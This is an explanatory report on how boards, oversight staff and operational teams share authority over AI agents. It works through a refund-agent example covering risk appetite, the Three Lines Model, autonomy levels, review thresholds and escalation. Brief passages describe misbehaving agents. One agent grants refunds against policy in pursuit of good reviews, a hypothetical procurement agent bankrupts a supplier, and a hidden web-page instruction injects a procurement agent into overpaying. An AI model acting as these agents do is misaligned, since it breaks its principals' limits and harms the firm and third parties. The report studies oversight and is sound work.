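# How boards, oversight functions and operational teams divide authority and responsibility for autonomous AI systems

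## What are the three layers, and what is divided among them?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, changing records or spending money. In an organisation that uses one, three layers share the work of deciding how much it may do without approval. The board, which sets the organisation's direction and supervises its executives, chooses which risks are worth taking. An oversight function (risk, compliance, safety or security staff) turns those choices into policies and limits, and challenges the people who run the systems. Operational teams build, deploy and run the agents day to day and are responsible for the immediate risks. The arrangement predates AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from banking and auditing.

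On November 30, 2026, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced new agents for customer service departments, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). In an ordinary case, a retailer might use such an agent to handle refunds. The agent would read a complaint, look up the order, decide whether to refund the customer, and make any payment without an employee's approval.

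The retailer's board has to decide whether the agent should issue refunds at all, and how much loss from mistaken refunds it will accept in return for quicker service (its risk appetite). It may also rule out some outcomes entirely, such as the agent turning away customers because they write poor English. The oversight function decides the amount above which a supervisor must approve a refund, the share of decisions that someone checks afterwards, and the rise in refunds that triggers a review. The operational team has to know which version of the agent is running, which records it can open, and what to do if refunds suddenly triple on a Saturday night.

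Organisations can draw the boundary between the second and third sets of questions in different places. In *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, Serine (2026), a co-founder of the company KLA Digital, has the business team define which outputs may go ahead automatically and which need a human signature, while compliance and risk staff decide what triggers a review and what evidence to keep. Serine's practical test of whether anyone has drawn the boundary is that someone in the business should be able to say in plain English where the system stops and a person must decide.

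### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

Authority is the recognised right to make a decision or permit an action. The retailer's agent has authority to pay refunds of up to, say, $200. Responsibility is the duty to see that something happens or does not happen. The head of customer service is responsible for seeing that refunds follow company policy. Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The head of customer service is accountable to the chief executive, the chief executive to the board, and the board to the shareholders. Liability is the legal consequence of a breach, such as damages or a penalty.

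The differences between authority, duty, accountability and liability matter when something goes wrong. If the retailer's agent wrongly refunds $180 to each of a thousand people, every payment is within its $200 limit. The head of customer service has a duty to prevent the payments but may have no authority to switch the agent off, because only the IT department can do that. The board has to explain the $180,000 loss, even though its members saw none of the refunds. The overpaid customers have no grounds to sue, but the retailer would face claims if the agent instead refused customers money that consumer law entitled them to.

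Corporate governance is designed to let boards delegate authority while remaining accountable. In *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020), the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, describes a board that delegates resources and authority to management but remains "ultimately accountable" for governance. In the same paper, the board also delegates responsibility, but it must then supervise whoever takes it on, so it still has a responsibility, though a different one.

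*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable digital identities, builds the same split into software. Ownership binds an agent to the person who answers for it. The owner separately delegates a limited right to act by issuing a credential to that agent alone. In the paper's example, a user called Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. After the second time, the permission lapses, but Alice is still the owner. Consumer products can also leave liability with the person who delegates. Grok Bot phones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who bear legal responsibility for the calls, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026).

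### Delegation to a person and to an AI agent

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises economists' standard account of why delegation between people is useful and why it goes wrong, and applies it to AI. Jensen and Meckling argued in 1976 that delegating saves the attention of the person in charge, but creates risk when the delegate has different aims and is expensive to monitor. Aghion and Tirole added in 1997 that the formal right to decide may not amount to control, because real authority goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. For example, a supervisor who approves three hundred refunds a day from an AI agent's one-line summaries has formal authority over all of them, but the agent chose what each summary mentions, so much of the real authority has moved to the agent.

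The retailer has familiar ways to control a human clerk. It starts the clerk on a low refund limit, reviews the first cases, and raises the limit as trust grows. The clerk also knows that paying refunds to friends can get them fired.

Limits and checking carry over to AI agents, but an agent often receives a vaguer mandate than the software it replaces. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and contrasts agents with earlier automated systems, which worked through a fixed set of actions. An older refund program pays if the purchase date falls within the returns window. An agent told to settle reasonable complaints has to decide what is reasonable, and the retailer may not have noticed that it delegated that judgement.

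*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, which is the set of decisions it may make, from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them in practice. An agent may have authority over every refund under $200 and still consult a person on half of them. The paper adapts a scale of autonomy from earlier work. At the lowest level, the agent only executes tasks that people have designed. At higher levels it forms the tasks, then breaks the goal into parts, and at the highest level it interprets the goal. People own the goal at every level, but owning it gives them less control when the agent decides what it means.

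An AI agent cannot be punished as an employee can, because it has no wages or career to lose. The retailer can switch it off, retrain it or replace it, but these are repairs. The agent can supply the explanation that accountability requires, as a log or even an apology, but a person still has to bear the consequences. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, which might suggest that they need no deterrent, but it also warns that their behaviour may depart from what users want.

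Amla (2026), a senior vice president at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes a customer who talked a customer service AI agent into a refund and then left a glowing public review. Nobody had hacked the agent, but it linked the refund to the review and began granting refunds more freely, against company policy, to satisfy customers. Amla does not name the company, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence, but it is plausible that an agent would respond this way to a reward nobody had meant to offer, with no threat of dismissal to deter it.

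Speed is a second difference. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the agent pays 2,000 refunds a day and a careful review takes three minutes. One reviewer can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing every refund would take thirteen people, and the retailer would gain little by replacing its clerks. If it checks one refund in twenty instead, one reviewer can do the work in five hours. A fault that affects a tenth of all refunds will show up the same day. A fault that affects one in a thousand produces two bad refunds a day, and the reviewer will take ten days on average to find the first, by which time the agent will have paid about twenty. That is tolerable for small refunds but may not be for large bank transfers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says it is crucial to determine how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate, but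 leaves the question open.

Copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake together. Suppose fifty clerks each have an independent 2% chance of misreading a new returns policy. On average, one of them gets it wrong. Fifty copies of an agent with the same model and instructions also average one error, but there is a 2% chance that all fifty are wrong and a 98% chance that none is. Real cases lie somewhere in between, since clerks share a training manual and copies of an agent meet different customers. The clerks cause small, steady losses and the copies cause rare, large ones, but a board report that gives only the average loss would show no difference between them.

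### The Three Lines Model

The best-known scheme for dividing such work inside an organisation is the Three Lines Model. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), Britain's Financial Services Authority noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", and European associations of risk managers and internal auditors published a diagram of the model in 2010. The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) adapted that diagram and became the dominant version. In the IIA's version, operational managers form the first line and own the risks. The second line consists of risk management, compliance and similar functions, which management sets up to ensure that the first line's controls work as intended. The third line is internal audit, whose staff are independent of management, test whether controls work and report to the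 board.

The 2020 revision removed "defense" from the name because, as the IIA (2020) explained, decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defense. It also presented the lines as roles that operate at the same time. One team, or even one person, may hold both first-line and second-line roles. A new statement has since replaced the revision. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page dates it to July 8, 2026 and describes it as written mainly for boards, with more emphasis on accountability. Protecht, which sells risk-management software, finds the core structure unchanged.

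The operational team corresponds to the first line and the oversight function to the second. The third line is internal audit, which sits outside the three layers. The 2013 paper explicitly excludes boards and senior management from the count because the lines serve them. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the board's roles logically make up a line too, but leaves them unnumbered to avoid confusion. At the retailer, internal audit would pull a sample of real refunds, trace each from the customer's complaint to the payment, and tell the board whether the limits had held. It would not run the refund agent or set its limits.

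Chief executives also don't fit neatly into one layer, since they stand between the board and the oversight function. Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Governance* (2012) rules, senior management must turn the board's operational risk framework into specific policies and procedures that business units can carry out and verify. A board's decision about refunds therefore usually reaches the oversight function through an executive who also wants the refund agent to succeed. In some countries the chief executive may also chair the board. The IIA's 2020 paper allows the heads of risk and compliance a direct line to the board, and notes that some regulators require it. But it describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge are part of management's decisions.

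It is also not always clear who belongs to the oversight function. Marks, a writer on risk and governance, points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* that information security staff do first-line work when they design and operate controls, and second-line work when they advise and challenge others. At the retailer, the same security engineer might grant the agent access to the payment system and later review that access. Marks also argues that risk staff do not set policy. They may recommend one, but management and often the board must approve it. On that view, executives delegate the oversight function's authority over the agent's limits and can take it back.

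Automation makes oversight even harder to separate from operations. The accountants' institute ICAEW observes that second-line compliance work is now often automated and runs alongside the first line in real time. For example, a program that blocks suspicious refunds before payment does the oversight function's work within the operation that function oversees.

### Deployers and developers

The retailer is a deployer, an organisation that uses AI agents in its own business. A developer of frontier models builds the most capable general-purpose models, and many other organisations' agents run on them. Often a vendor between the two packages a model into a product. Some companies are both developer and deployer, such as those that use their own models at their support desks.

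The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is for organisations that deploy AI agents. It is voluntary and covers both organisations that build their own agents and those that use someone else's, all of which remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework also advises organisations to make clear how they split risks and obligations with outside parties such as model developers, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

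The split matters because each side controls things that the other cannot. The retailer can lower the refund limit immediately, but it had no say in how the developer trained the model and may learn of changes to the model only after they are made. The developer can test the model for dangerous abilities and hold back its release, but it does not know the retailer's returns policy. Their boards' decisions therefore differ in how many companies they can affect. If the retailer's board misjudges its agent, the retailer first loses money on its own refunds, whereas a flaw that the developer's board lets through can appear in the agents of every company that builds on the model.

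## What should the board decide itself?

A board cannot approve each refund, but it can set the terms on which everyone else works. Banks have long done this, and much of the vocabulary comes from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. The principles are mainly for institutions large enough to endanger the financial system, but their four central terms also fit a retailer with an AI agent that handles refunds.

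### Capacity, appetite, limits and profile

Risk capacity is the most risk an organisation can take on with its current resources without breaking a constraint, such as a legal minimum or an obligation to customers. If the retailer could lose up to $3 million in a year without breaking the terms of its bank loans, that amount is its financial capacity. The Financial Stability Board also counts technical infrastructure, expertise and risk management skill as part of capacity, and an organisation using AI agents may run out of these before it runs out of money. If the retailer's staff can trace and correct 500 bad refunds a week, and a fault could produce 5,000, the company lacks the capacity for that fault however much cash it holds.

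Risk appetite is the amount and kinds of risk the organisation is willing to take within its capacity. The retailer's board might accept $400,000 a year in mistaken refunds. Risk limits divide that sum among parts of the business, such as $250,000 for the agent that handles complaints and $150,000 for another that handles returned parcels.

The risk profile is an assessment of the risk the organisation is running at a given moment. If the complaints agent pays 2,000 refunds a day, averaging $40, and 0.5% of them are mistaken, it loses $400 a day, or $146,000 a year, which is within its limit. If a change to the model raises the error rate to 2%, the loss rises to $584,000 a year. The company could absorb that loss, which is far below its capacity, but the loss exceeds its whole risk appetite and so is more than the board agreed to accept.

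Under the 2013 principles, the chief executive and the heads of risk and finance help draft the risk appetite statement, and the board approves it. Some boards only "receive and note" a statement that management has approved. The Financial Stability Board observes that boards that approve the statement themselves tend to understand their institution's risk appetite better, though this may also be because better-informed boards insist on approving it.

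Singapore's central bank now also expects boards and senior managers of all financial institutions to set a clear risk appetite as part of overseeing AI, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The oversight requirements apply from October 2027 and the controls on individual systems a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, so institutions have to decide how much risk they will accept before they finish building the controls.

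### Losses to accept and outcomes to forbid

Some losses are worth accepting for a benefit, and the board has to set the limit. A useful decision might read: "We accept up to $400,000 a year in mistaken refunds, and no more than $20,000 in any week, so that customers get an answer within an hour." It gives an amount, a period and a reason. Staff can divide the amount among several agents, and if answers start to take a day, they can see that the losses no longer bring the intended benefit.

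Any board could approve the statement "We have a low appetite for AI risk" without an argument, because it settles nothing. The head of customer service cannot tell from it whether the agent's refund limit should be $50 or $500, and no measurement could show that anyone had breached it. It also obscures a trade-off, since an agent that demands more proof will pay fewer undeserved refunds but refuse more deserved ones. A manager who wants to spend less on refunds and a manager who wants fewer angry customers could both cite the statement as support.

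Other outcomes are unacceptable whatever the expected benefit. A prohibition on them should be specific enough for engineers to implement and auditors to test, such as "No agent may send customers' card details to anyone except our payment processor." "Our agents must never harm a customer" is too broad, because an agent will soon breach it in a minor way, such as by wrongly refusing a refund, and staff who learn to overlook that breach may overlook more serious ones.

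*Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide for directors from the Australian law firm MinterEllison, calls such prohibitions "bright lines". Its examples include decisions with significant legal consequences, actions that affect vulnerable people, and irreversible transactions above a set value. An agent must not do these things independently, but a person may still do or approve them. The retailer's ban on leaking card details is different because it applies to people too. A board should make clear which kind of ban it means, because human approval makes an action acceptable only under the first kind.

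The board also needs prohibitions to prevent harm that appears in the accounts as a gain. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, Sharma (2026) imagines a procurement agent that renegotiates contracts so hard that a critical supplier collapses. The accounts would have shown each new contract as a saving, and none of a budget for losses would have been used until deliveries stopped.

A written ban does not by itself restrain software. As part of a review of a group of large institutions in late 2025, APRA (2026), the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, looked at staff use of AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases the institutions relied on policies or on detecting misuse afterwards, and had no technical restrictions to prevent it.

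### The acceptance set

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give the two kinds of decision a mathematical form. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. They treat a risk appetite statement as a set of acceptable outcomes:

A = { X : ES(Xₖ, τₖ) ≤ Bₖ for every k, and P(irreversible catastrophe) ≤ ε }

X is the harm that one session with the agent may still do after all the controls have acted. Because this harm is uncertain, X represents a range of possible results with their probabilities. Xₖ is the harm of kind k, and the kinds in the paper's running example are money lost, data exposed and rules broken. Bₖ is the budget for each kind. ES (expected shortfall) is the average harm in the worst sessions, and τₖ sets the share of sessions that count as the worst, so τₖ = 0.99 means the worst 1%. P means probability, and ε is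 the highest probability of an irreversible catastrophe that the organisation will tolerate. A, the acceptance set, contains every X that passes all these tests.

The average loss in the worst sessions matters because simpler measures can hide large losses. Suppose that, of 1,000 sessions, 990 lose nothing, eight lose $500 each and two lose $80,000 each. A report that 99% of sessions lost nothing would be true, but it would omit that the other ten lost $16,400 on average. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee of customer service agents without controls, 99% of sessions lost less than about $17,000, while the remaining 1% lost about $166,000 on average.

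Within the oversight function, the finance department owns the budget for money, the head of information security the one for data, and the compliance department the one for rule-breaking. Nagaraj and Lee reserve trades between these budgets for the board or an enterprise risk committee, which looks at all the organisation's risks together. For example, if the retailer let the agent read customers' full purchase histories to cut refund losses, it would be accepting more exposure of data in return for less loss of money. To judge such a trade, the committee can use their model to calculate how much the company would save on controls by loosening each budget slightly.

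The board, the lawyers or a regulator sets the limit on irreversible catastrophes, and it can't be relaxed in return for savings elsewhere. Even a low limit, ε, is a weak safeguard for a busy system. If ε is one catastrophe per 1,000 sessions, an agent that handles a million sessions a year could cause 1,000 catastrophes without exceeding it. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want the company to make the catastrophic action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to take it.

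They also show when checking the agent's work cannot be enough. In their example, an irreversible transfer costs at least $50,000 and, under the worst conditions they allow for, happens in about 0.59% of sessions. Those sessions make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss across that 1% is at least 59% of $50,000, or about $29,500, against a budget of $2,500. If reviewers cannot intercept the transfer, no amount of reviewing, or of reversing other mistakes, will bring the average within budget.

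That "if" matters because, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, reviewers who block some of the transfers lower the minimum in proportion. Catching nine in ten would bring it to about $3,000, which is still over budget, but a slightly better review might bring it under. All their figures are illustrative, and they describe estimating real ones as an open problem, since attackers try to make past frequencies a poor guide. The retailer also can't design out every unacceptable outcome. It can withhold permission to transfer money, but withholding permissions won't stop an agent from treating customers with poor English worse than others, so the retailer can only test for that and correct it.

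Budgets for single sessions also don't account for losses when many agents fail together. In the simulation, covering the recoverable losses of 256 agents took the equivalent of $153 in reserve per agent when the agents were independent, and $782 when they all shared one underlying model. A department that runs a single agent would not notice the difference, so the board needs a budget for all the company's agents together.

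### Other decisions to reserve

Besides setting the risk appetite and deciding which outcomes to prohibit, a board has good reason to make four decisions itself: the maximum autonomy any agent may have, which uses to forbid, who has the authority to stop an agent, and what the board must be told and how quickly.

Evans and colleagues describe a range of autonomy, from recommending actions, to acting within set boundaries while people monitor, to deciding and acting independently. The retailer's board might allow agents to pay refunds within boundaries but only to recommend closing a customer's account. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, reports that Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, asked why an AI agent should have looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager. The manager's boundaries are better used as an upper limit than as a target, because a portfolio manager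 works more slowly than an agent and has a career to lose. The limit also needs revisiting, because an agent that gains access to a new database may pose a different risk even if its product name stays the same. Evans and colleagues advise reassessing agents whenever their autonomy, access or surroundings change materially.

Forbidden uses are whole jobs that the company will not give to an agent. The retailer's board might decide that no agent will dismiss staff or set their pay, even if a trial went well. Without such a decision, each department would settle the question for itself when a vendor offered it a product.

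The board should decide who may stop an agent, because otherwise the choice may fall to an executive whose targets depend on keeping it running. Evans and colleagues recommend that people without specialist technical knowledge be able to stop an agent immediately, and that the company test this as it tests other emergency plans. The board should also decide who may restart the agent, at least after it has produced an outcome the board had forbidden.

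Boards meet rarely, so reporting to them has to follow a rule set in advance. The retailer's agent would pay about 180,000 refunds between two quarterly meetings. The Financial Stability Board asks the chief executive to write a policy for notifying the board of serious breaches, and the head of risk to promptly report any breach that could take the institution beyond its risk appetite. The retailer's board could ask to be told about a forbidden outcome within a day, a weekly overspend within the week, and everything else at its next meeting.

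The board should not set the $200 limit on a single refund, because staff who noticed fraud on a Saturday would have to wait for a meeting to lower it. It is less clear who should approve an agent's goals. Sharma argues that boards cannot check thousands of small decisions and should govern what the agent is rewarded for. That would have helped with the procurement agent, whose trouble began with its goal. But a retailer that buys its agent does not control the model's training, and few directors could judge that training. Directors can approve a plain statement of the goal and the measure of success, and ask what the agent might damage in pursuing the goal.

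### Full board or committee

According to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*, the full board typically oversees AI strategy, and its committees handle other duties. Only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 15% in 2021.

The full board is the natural body to set risk appetite and prohibitions, since only it can weigh lost revenue against harm to customers for the whole company. But it has little time for any one subject. An audit or risk committee already hears from internal audit and follows breaches of limits, so it can compare the agents' risk profile with the risk appetite every quarter. However, its agenda is usually full of financial matters, and it may treat an agent as ordinary software. APRA saw a tendency to treat AI this way in the institutions it examined, and linked it to weak monitoring of AI systems after launch.

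A dedicated technology or safety committee can spend an afternoon on a single agent and recruit members who understand it, but other directors may then stop asking questions. A technology committee set up to drive AI adoption is also badly placed to argue for delay, whereas a safety committee can do so without working against its purpose. For a retailer with a few agents, the risk committee is probably enough, provided the full board still decides on risk appetite and prohibitions. A separate committee makes more sense where AI is the main product or could cause irreversible harm.

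### Do directors know enough?

Directors may lack the knowledge and time to set any of these terms well. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) describes them as part-time overseers who meet periodically and rely heavily on what management gives them. APRA found that many boards were still developing the technical literacy to challenge management on AI and relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries. Directors seem to recognise the gap. *The 2026 AI Board Playbook* (Pellet) reports a survey in which they ranked AI as their second most pressing concern and named it the most overlooked area of board oversight.

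The objection that directors lack technical knowledge is weaker for some decisions than others. A director doesn't need engineering knowledge to decide that $400,000 is a fair price for faster service, or that a leak of card details is intolerable. But a director does need technical knowledge to judge whether the company can enforce a ban on such leaks, or to notice that a reassuring average hides two losses of $80,000.

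Appointing an expert director gives the board some of that knowledge. The expert can ask the vendor difficult questions and tell the other directors when the answers are poor. But if only one of ten directors is an expert, the others may all defer to that person, and expertise in AI goes out of date quickly.

Independent reporting gives the board a source of information besides the executives who want the agent to succeed. The Financial Stability Board says the head of risk should report to the board regularly, and boards should obtain an independent assessment of the whole framework, from outsiders if necessary. But the assessors may know little more about AI than the directors. APRA found that many risk and internal audit teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to examine AI, especially where agents were involved. For now, many boards would have to pay for outside help.

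AI tools could let directors analyse the company for themselves. Jørgensen expects such tools to narrow the information gap between boards and executives, and eventually to raise the standard of diligence that courts and investors expect of directors. But Deloitte found in July 2026 that nearly half of public companies had yet to formally enable or standardise the use of AI in board work. A tool that reads only management's papers will also miss whatever management left out. A tool that could search the refund records directly would help the retailer's directors more, though they would still need to know what to look for.

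One of Sharma's suggestions requires little technical knowledge from directors. The board picks a single high-stakes decision that an agent made and asks management to defend it as if in court, by tracing it back to the company's stated objectives and to human intent. If managers cannot, Sharma says, the system should not be running. The exercise would probably not uncover a rare fault, such as one that affects one refund in a thousand, but directors would quickly learn whether anyone in the company can explain what the agent is doing.

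## How does the board's risk appetite become limits on a system?

A board may accept a yearly sum in mistaken refunds, but an agent can't use that total to decide a single refund, so the oversight function has to turn it into rules that software can apply to each one. This takes six steps: sort the agent's uses, decide how freely it may act in each, set thresholds (values at which a case gets different treatment, such as human approval), write down who takes over when a case crosses one, choose indicators, and revise the limits as results come in.

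In another invented example, a larger retailer has an agent that pays 10,000 refunds a day, and its board accepts $1 million a year in mistaken refunds.

### Sorting uses and assigning autonomy levels

One agent may do several jobs with very different consequences. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes classifying each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and the reversibility of errors. Xavier designed the scheme for public bodies and has not tested it, but a retailer could use it too. The retailer's agent answers questions about orders, pays small and large refunds, and could close the accounts of customers it flags for fraud. The retailer can correct a wrong answer in the next message and sometimes recover a mistaken payment, but a customer whose account it wrongly closes may never come back.

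The oversight function then decides how freely the agent may act in each use. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the oil company ExxonMobil that assesses what a system can do separately from what it is allowed to do. Reviewers rate capability first. A C1 system returns a result when someone calls it, C2 gives advice, C3 completes tasks that a person has defined, C4 plans its own route to a goal, and C5 can run a whole operation.

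The reviewers then decide what the system may do. At A1, it performs one bounded task each time a person asks. At A2, it recommends and people act. At A3, it acts under supervision, and people must approve its actions or be able to reverse or contain them. At A4, it pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and nobody approves the individual steps. At A5, it makes decisions within policies, and people only write those policies.

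A system's permission level cannot exceed its capability level, so a C3 system can have at most A3 permission. If the reviewers find the risk at a given level unacceptable, they choose a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company does not deploy the system in that form.

ExxonMobil runs both of the paper's example systems one level below their ceilings. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan the whole repair itself (C4), but a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so a person approves consequential actions (A3). The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3), but it only gives advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed down a well. The examples show that ExxonMobil's staff can apply the method, but not that it prevents harm, because the paper gives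 no error or accident rates. The paper also leaves the hardest judgement, whether a risk is acceptable, to the company's existing risk questionnaires.

The retailer's agent works out its own steps for settling a complaint, so it would probably rate C4. The oversight function might allow A4 for small refunds, A3 for large ones (with a person approving each payment), and A2 for closing accounts. None of these levels can exceed the board's maximum for autonomy. If that maximum were A3, the retailer would need a dependable way to reverse or contain mistaken small refunds, or a person to approve each one.

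### Who sets each limit

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides this work among a governance council, an AI governance officer and engineers. The council sits below the board and has members from security, privacy, legal, technology and business teams, plus one from outside the organisation. The table below paraphrases the scheme.

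| Matter | Who is accountable | Who does the work | When it goes to the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much an agent may do | Council | Officer and engineers | Someone grants more autonomy than the council set for that kind of task |
| Blocking actions outside the limits | Officer | Engineers | Checks cover too few actions, or an action bypasses them |
| Records of actions | Officer | Engineers | An action leaves no record |
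| Tests before release | Council | Officer and engineers | Someone overrides a failed test, or releases a system without testing some group of cases |
| Monitoring | Officer | Engineers | Staff take too long to reconstruct what an agent did |
| Spending limits and automatic halts | Council | Officer and engineers | A halt occurs, or an irreversible action goes ahead without review |
| Changes to the rules | Council | Officer, who consults engineers | Someone changes a rule without recording it |

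At the retailer, the officer might propose that a person approve every refund above $200. The council would accept or change the figure, and the engineers would make the payment system reject unapproved refunds above the limit. Darapaneni and colleagues insist that the council must have the power to decide as well as recommend. Otherwise the officer would need a senior executive's consent for each limit, and that executive may be the one who wants the agent to succeed.

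The officer is accountable for blocking, records and monitoring, and also audits the engineers' work on them. This is the weak point, because an officer who finds a gap would have to report their own failure. Internal audit is better placed to check all three.

### Which refunds deserve a review?

Of the retailer's 10,000 daily refunds, 9,800 are for $200 or less. They average $30, and 0.4% of them are mistaken. The other 200 average $600, and 2% of them are mistaken. If the retailer loses the full amount of each mistaken refund, its expected losses are:

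small refunds: 9,800 × 0.004 × $30 = $1,176 a day

large refunds: 200 × 0.02 × $600 = $2,400 a day

The total is $3,576 a day, or about $1.31 million a year, well over the board's $1 million. Large refunds are 2% of the cases but account for two-thirds of the loss.

To decide which refunds a person should review, let p be the probability that a refund is mistaken, L the loss if it is, s the share of errors that reviewers catch, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the retailer pays c and still loses p(1 − s)L on average, because reviewers miss some errors. A review is therefore worthwhile when c + p(1 − s)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

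p × L × s > c

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. This rule uses the probability of error that remains after review, so it can account for mistakes that reviewers introduce, such as refusing a refund the agent had correctly approved.

Suppose a human review costs $3 and catches 80% of errors. Reviewing a typical small refund saves about 10 cents (0.004 × $30 × 0.8), and reviewing a typical large one saves $9.60 (0.02 × $600 × 0.8), so only reviews of large refunds save more than they cost. Reviewing all the large refunds reduces the expected loss to $1,656 a day, or about $604,000 a year, and costs $219,000 a year. Reviewing the small refunds as well would cost another $10.7 million a year and save about $343,000.

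By the same rule, at an error rate of 2%, a review pays for itself on any refund above $187.50, so $200 is a sensible round threshold. Lonkar points out that no single confidence level suits every case. In this example, a $30 refund is worth reviewing only if the chance of error is above 12.5%, while a $600 refund is worth reviewing if it is above 0.625%.

The retailer also needs enough reviewers. At three minutes each, 200 reviews take ten hours, and a busy December could double that. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the work down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Without such a rule, reviews will probably become quicker and worse.

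### When reviewers tire or the agent gets worse

The review rule minimises the combined cost of errors and reviews. It doesn't include the board's $1 million loss budget, so the oversight function has to check separately that the resulting loss stays within that budget, including when conditions get worse.

If tired reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the yearly loss rises to about $955,000, just within the budget. If the agent's error rates then double, perhaps after a change to the model, the loss reaches about $1.91 million. Even alert reviewers would then let through about $1.21 million. To get back to $1 million by reviewing small refunds, they would have to check nearly 3,000 a day, which would cost about $3.3 million a year. Halting the agent and fixing it is far cheaper, so the retailer needs a rule for halting it automatically.

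The halt should depend on the errors that reviewers find, because the yearly total is too slow a signal. At a rate of $1.91 million a year, the retailer would take 191 days to lose its first million. Alert reviewers normally find about 22 mistaken large refunds a week, and would find about 45 if error rates doubled. If errors are independent, a rule that halts large refunds when reviewers find 37 in a week would detect a doubling within a week about nine times in ten and cause a false alarm about once in seven years.

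That rule fails if reviewers tire as errors rise. If errors double and reviewers catch half the share they did before, they still find about 22 a week, so the count looks normal even though losses have more than tripled, from $604,000 a year to $1.91 million. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 80% of the planted errors, 22 real finds would imply about 28 mistaken refunds that week, but if they caught only 40%, the same 22 would imply about 56. The retailer therefore needs a second trigger, based on the catch rate.

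### What the averages hide

The $600 average for large refunds can hide rare large losses, just as the averages that reach the board can. One of the day's 200 large refunds might be for $20,500 and the rest for $500 each. A second threshold could require two people to approve any refund above $5,000.

Errors can also come in groups. If the agent misread a new returns policy and wrongly paid 30% of small refunds, the errors would cost $88,200 a day and use up the roughly $396,000 left in the board's budget in less than five days. The review rule would not catch them because it doesn't cover small refunds.

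A daily check of 50 small refunds chosen at random would cost about $55,000 a year. Reviewers would find about one ordinary error a week, which would save almost nothing, but they would find about a dozen errors on the first day of the faulty policy. The check would be worth paying for as an alarm, even though it fails the test p × L × s > c for each refund.

Darapaneni and colleagues describe another way for errors to accumulate. In their example, a procurement agent may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier hides an instruction on its web page for the agent to treat a rival as unavailable, and the agent buys from that supplier forty times at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Each order is within the limit, so thresholds need to cover totals over time as well as single payments. The retailer refunds about $414,000 a day, or $17,250 an hour if refunds are spread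 evenly. If refunds tripled, an automatic halt at $40,000 in any one hour would stop them in less than an hour.

They also give a formula for the share of actions an agent should take without review, in which harm grows as errors spread through other unreviewed actions:

cost per action = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that go unreviewed, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, the organisation should review everything when h is larger than c and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. With β at 1.5 and h at 80% of c, only 8% of actions should go unreviewed. For the retailer's small refunds, where h is 12 cents and c is $3, β would have to exceed 12 before any routine review paid for itself. The paper acknowledges that nobody has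 estimated these quantities for a real agent, so the retailer can't yet rely on a number from the formula.

Passing a test without errors also cannot prove that a forbidden outcome will never occur. Lonkar calculates that a system must complete about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below one in 1,000. That assurance is too weak for an outcome such as a leak of card details, so the retailer still has to deny the agent access to them.

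### Writing escalation rules

Escalation means passing a decision or problem to someone with more authority under a stated rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one such rule, under which the agent escalates if its probability of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit.

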